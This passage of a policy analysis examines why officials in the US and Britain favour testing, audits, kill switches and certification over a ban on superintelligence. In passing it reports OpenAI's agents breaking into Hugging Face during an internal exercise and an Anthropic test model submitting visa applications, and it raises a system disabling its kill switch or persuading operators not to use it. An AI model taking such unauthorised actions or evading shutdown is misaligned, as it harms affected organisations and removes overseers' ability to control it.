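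This leaves the most likely sponsors of a ban more vulnerable than the November results suggest. Many are progressive Democrats in safe seats, who could realistically lose only in a primary. A super PAC could attack them there without mentioning AI, as Leading the Future did with Bores. They could respond by naming the donors, as Andrews did, and Democratic primary voters are probably the voters least sympathetic to technology billionaires. House members won't face another primary until 2028, so a member who sponsors a ban early in 2027 has about a year before attack ads could do much damage.

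## What do officials who reject a prohibition support instead?

Senator Ted Cruz finds AI frightening but did not sponsor a ban. He instead spent September 2026 negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. People who knew about the talks thought no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

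US senators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

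Whether this bill could stop a superintelligence depends on its wording, which the senators had not published when the talks became known. If officials could block only a model's release, a company could still build a superintelligence and use it internally. If they could also block training, the commerce secretary could use the bill to ban superintelligence, though a secretary who answers to President Trump probably wouldn't. Cruz also said the bill was meant to deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", so it might not cover a system that escaped human control without helping anyone build a weapon.

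The negotiators soon disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said committee work would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill had not become law by early December. Cruz and Thune will lose control of the Senate's committees and timetable in January.

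### Testing, kill switches and certificates

The older S. 2938, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The committee had not voted on it by September, when the two senators began pressing for a vote.

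This bill would not stop a developer either, because a company could take part in the testing, get alarming results and keep building. The minimum fine for not taking part is $1 million a day, which is small for the largest companies. The $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September would cover it for 82 years. The provision most relevant to a prohibition would require the department to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, but Congress would still have to act on the proposals.

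The "kill switch" bill that Ted Lieu wrote with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran would leave companies free to build a superintelligence. It would protect people only if the system could not disable the switch or talk its operators out of using it.

Ro Khanna's plan goes furthest of the alternatives. Gold reported that it includes certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. If nobody could use a model without a certificate, the agency could refuse to certify a superintelligence. The main difference from a ban is that regulators would decide, and could reverse their decision without a new law.

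### The White House Accord

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

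Under the voluntary safety pact signed by Trump and AI company CEOs, auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A superintelligence that worked as intended would pass such an audit. The companies also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking into others.

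The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No law requires companies to keep these promises, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish companies for deceiving the public about what they do.

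Trump's task force sounded tougher in October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. It told companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) noted that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had dismissed Jacob Coxon's warnings, is now building the system through which companies will report incidents.

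### Two models taken offline

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Officials would use that time to look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave officials no authority to block a launch.

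In the same month, export controls gave the government another way to stop a company from offering its models. The Commerce Department's controls led Anthropic to suspend two.

Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, which may help explain how an export rule could take a model offline. If applied strictly, such a rule could slow the development of superintelligence, because the leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers. But it could not prohibit that development, since a company could continue with American staff.

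The restriction is good evidence that the administration will disrupt a leading American AI company when it thinks security requires it, but weaker evidence that officials would accept a general ban. Officials who want to win a race against China could still support keeping a powerful model away from foreigners, whereas a ban would stop America from building the model at all. Relations between the White House and Anthropic were also poor, so officials may have been more willing to act against Anthropic than against another company.

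### Britain's institute and regulators

The British government relies on existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, which tests models. The institute is part of a government department and gets access to models by agreement with the companies that develop them. It can warn ministers about a model but cannot forbid anyone to build or release it.

Britain's Conservative government set out a policy in 2023 under which existing regulators apply common principles, such as safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator deals with AI in banks. None is responsible for general-purpose systems as such.

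The data-protection regulator probably has the most useful power, because it can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator raised concerns. Meta resumed three months later, after making it easier for users to object. The regulator can interrupt training, but only on privacy grounds, and a developer could avoid this by training on other data.

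Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Such a law could matter outside Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Ministers have not introduced the law, and Britain's existing arrangements could not stop a superintelligence.

### Who moved after the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials' responses help show why they oppose a ban. An official who refused one only because loss of control seemed far-fetched should have become more open to it. The table compares what six officials wanted before the breach with what they wanted by early December.

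| Official | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | A halt to building data centres | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Ansari | Attention to AI's use in war, its energy demand and its effect on the climate | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
| Cruz | Light regulation, and waivers from federal rules | A duty of care covering catastrophic risks |
| Hawley | The federal testing programme | The same programme, and an investigation of OpenAI |
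| Lieu | A kill switch | The same, and a select committee on AI |
| Trump | Voluntary testing before release | Voluntary audits and incident reports |

Cruz had wanted to let companies seek ten-year waivers. His position has since changed considerably, though it began to change before the breach. After Trump's June order, he said Congress must address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China" (quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*).

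Hawley pressed harder but kept the same remedy. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and called the test that led to the breach "reckless", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He and Blumenthal then told Senate leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", in a letter that Solender obtained. Their bill's penalties apply only once a company deploys a system, but the breach happened during an exercise inside OpenAI. Speaker Mike Johnson's position hardly changed. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and sent the House home until after the election.

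The effect of the breach is hard to separate from that of Coxon's resignation in September, which prompted many more members to speak. LaCasse reported that Coxon's warning largely motivated the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill, but the warning more likely gave momentum to an existing bill, because companies were already commenting on a draft within days of the resignation. Congress was also away for most of August, so some members may have been waiting to return before they responded to the breach.

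Agents had broken into computers and OpenAI had been slow to notice, so most officials who reacted asked for testing, shutdown controls and prompt reports. These measures are a reasonable response to a security failure, and supporting them doesn't require an opinion on superintelligence. The breach therefore seems to have persuaded many more officials that current AI needs supervision than that superintelligence should never exist.

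### Supporters and colleagues who resemble them

Sanders, Casar and Ansari are the members who have most clearly backed a ban. Three people are too few for statistical analysis, but comparing them with similar colleagues can rule out some simple explanations.

Party and ideology matter, since all three sit with the Democrats and belong to the party's left, and no Republican has joined them. But the Congressional Progressive Caucus has nearly 100 members, and most have not publicly endorsed the ban. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez shares Sanders's politics and introduced the data-centre bill with him, but coverage of the ban's launch did not name her as a sponsor. She may still support it, and the House was about to begin a six-week recess, which left little time to recruit sponsors.

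Electoral safety doesn't distinguish the supporters from the other officials. Casar and Ansari represent heavily Democratic districts, but so do Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna and Lieu. Cruz and Hawley, like Sanders, are not up for reelection until 2030.

The presence of the industry doesn't explain much either. Vermont has little of it, but Casar represents part of Austin, a major technology centre, and Ansari represents part of Phoenix, where chip manufacturing is expanding quickly. Khanna's district in Silicon Valley includes Nvidia's headquarters, but he still wants criminal penalties for AI companies.

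Committee membership shows a clearer pattern. Casar and Ansari both sit on House Oversight, which mainly investigates, and Sanders is not on Senate Commerce, which Cruz chairs. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote a broad AI bill, sit on its House counterpart, Energy and Commerce. Members of these two commerce committees would have to negotiate the details of an AI law, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they have more reason to start with something the other party might accept. They also meet more lobbyists. Ocasio-Cortez is an exception, because she sits on Energy and Commerce and still proposed the data-centre moratorium.

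Members with technical training have also preferred narrower measures. Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte a master's in AI, while Bill Foster, who with Lieu leads the push for a select committee, was a physicist. They may understand better than their colleagues how hard a ban would be to draft. But each also has his own project to promote, which is a common reason not to adopt someone else's.

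The ban's sponsors came to it from economic policy. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists an earlier bill by Casar against companies that use AI and surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. A politician used to confronting large companies can support a ban that the industry would hate more easily than Cruz can, regardless of what either of them thinks about extinction.

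### Do milder laws lead to a ban or replace it?

People who signed the accord or helped bring it about disagree about its purpose. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could prepare the way for stricter rules if Amodei is right, but if most legislators agree with Sacks, it gives them a reason to do nothing more.

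Some limited international agreements have soon led to stronger ones, while others have not. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protecting the ozone layer but did not require them to cut any chemical. Two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons above ground. That removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the United States then carried out more tests than it had before the treaty. Countries did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not come into force.

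The accord looks more like the test-ban treaty. It targets the kind of visible accident that frightened people in 2026. If it succeeds, companies could keep making their systems more capable with fewer alarming headlines. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more like the Vienna Convention, because it would give the government its own experts, regular test results and options for preventing superintelligence. A later Congress could build on those much more easily than on a company's promise to hire an auditor.

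Support for a ban falls sharply when pollsters offer guardrails instead, which is some evidence that milder laws reduce the pressure for a ban. But voters might ask for more if they saw guardrails fail. The accord also shouldn't be blamed for stopping the Senate talks, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill on the morning before Trump and the companies signed it.

Some campaigners for a ban are also pursuing smaller steps. ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups, asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state rules with weaker federal ones.

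Congress has passed few AI laws. Of the more than 40 AI bills in Steptoe's tracker, only one had become law by August 2026, an act against publishing sexual images of people without their consent. California has gone further than Congress since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but LaCasse noted that even the state's 2026 laws on independent assessors and auditors lack that bill's shutdown requirement.

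Even if these steps eventually lead to a ban, they may be too slow. California's new laws require a system of independent assessment by January 2028 and a register of auditors by January 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.
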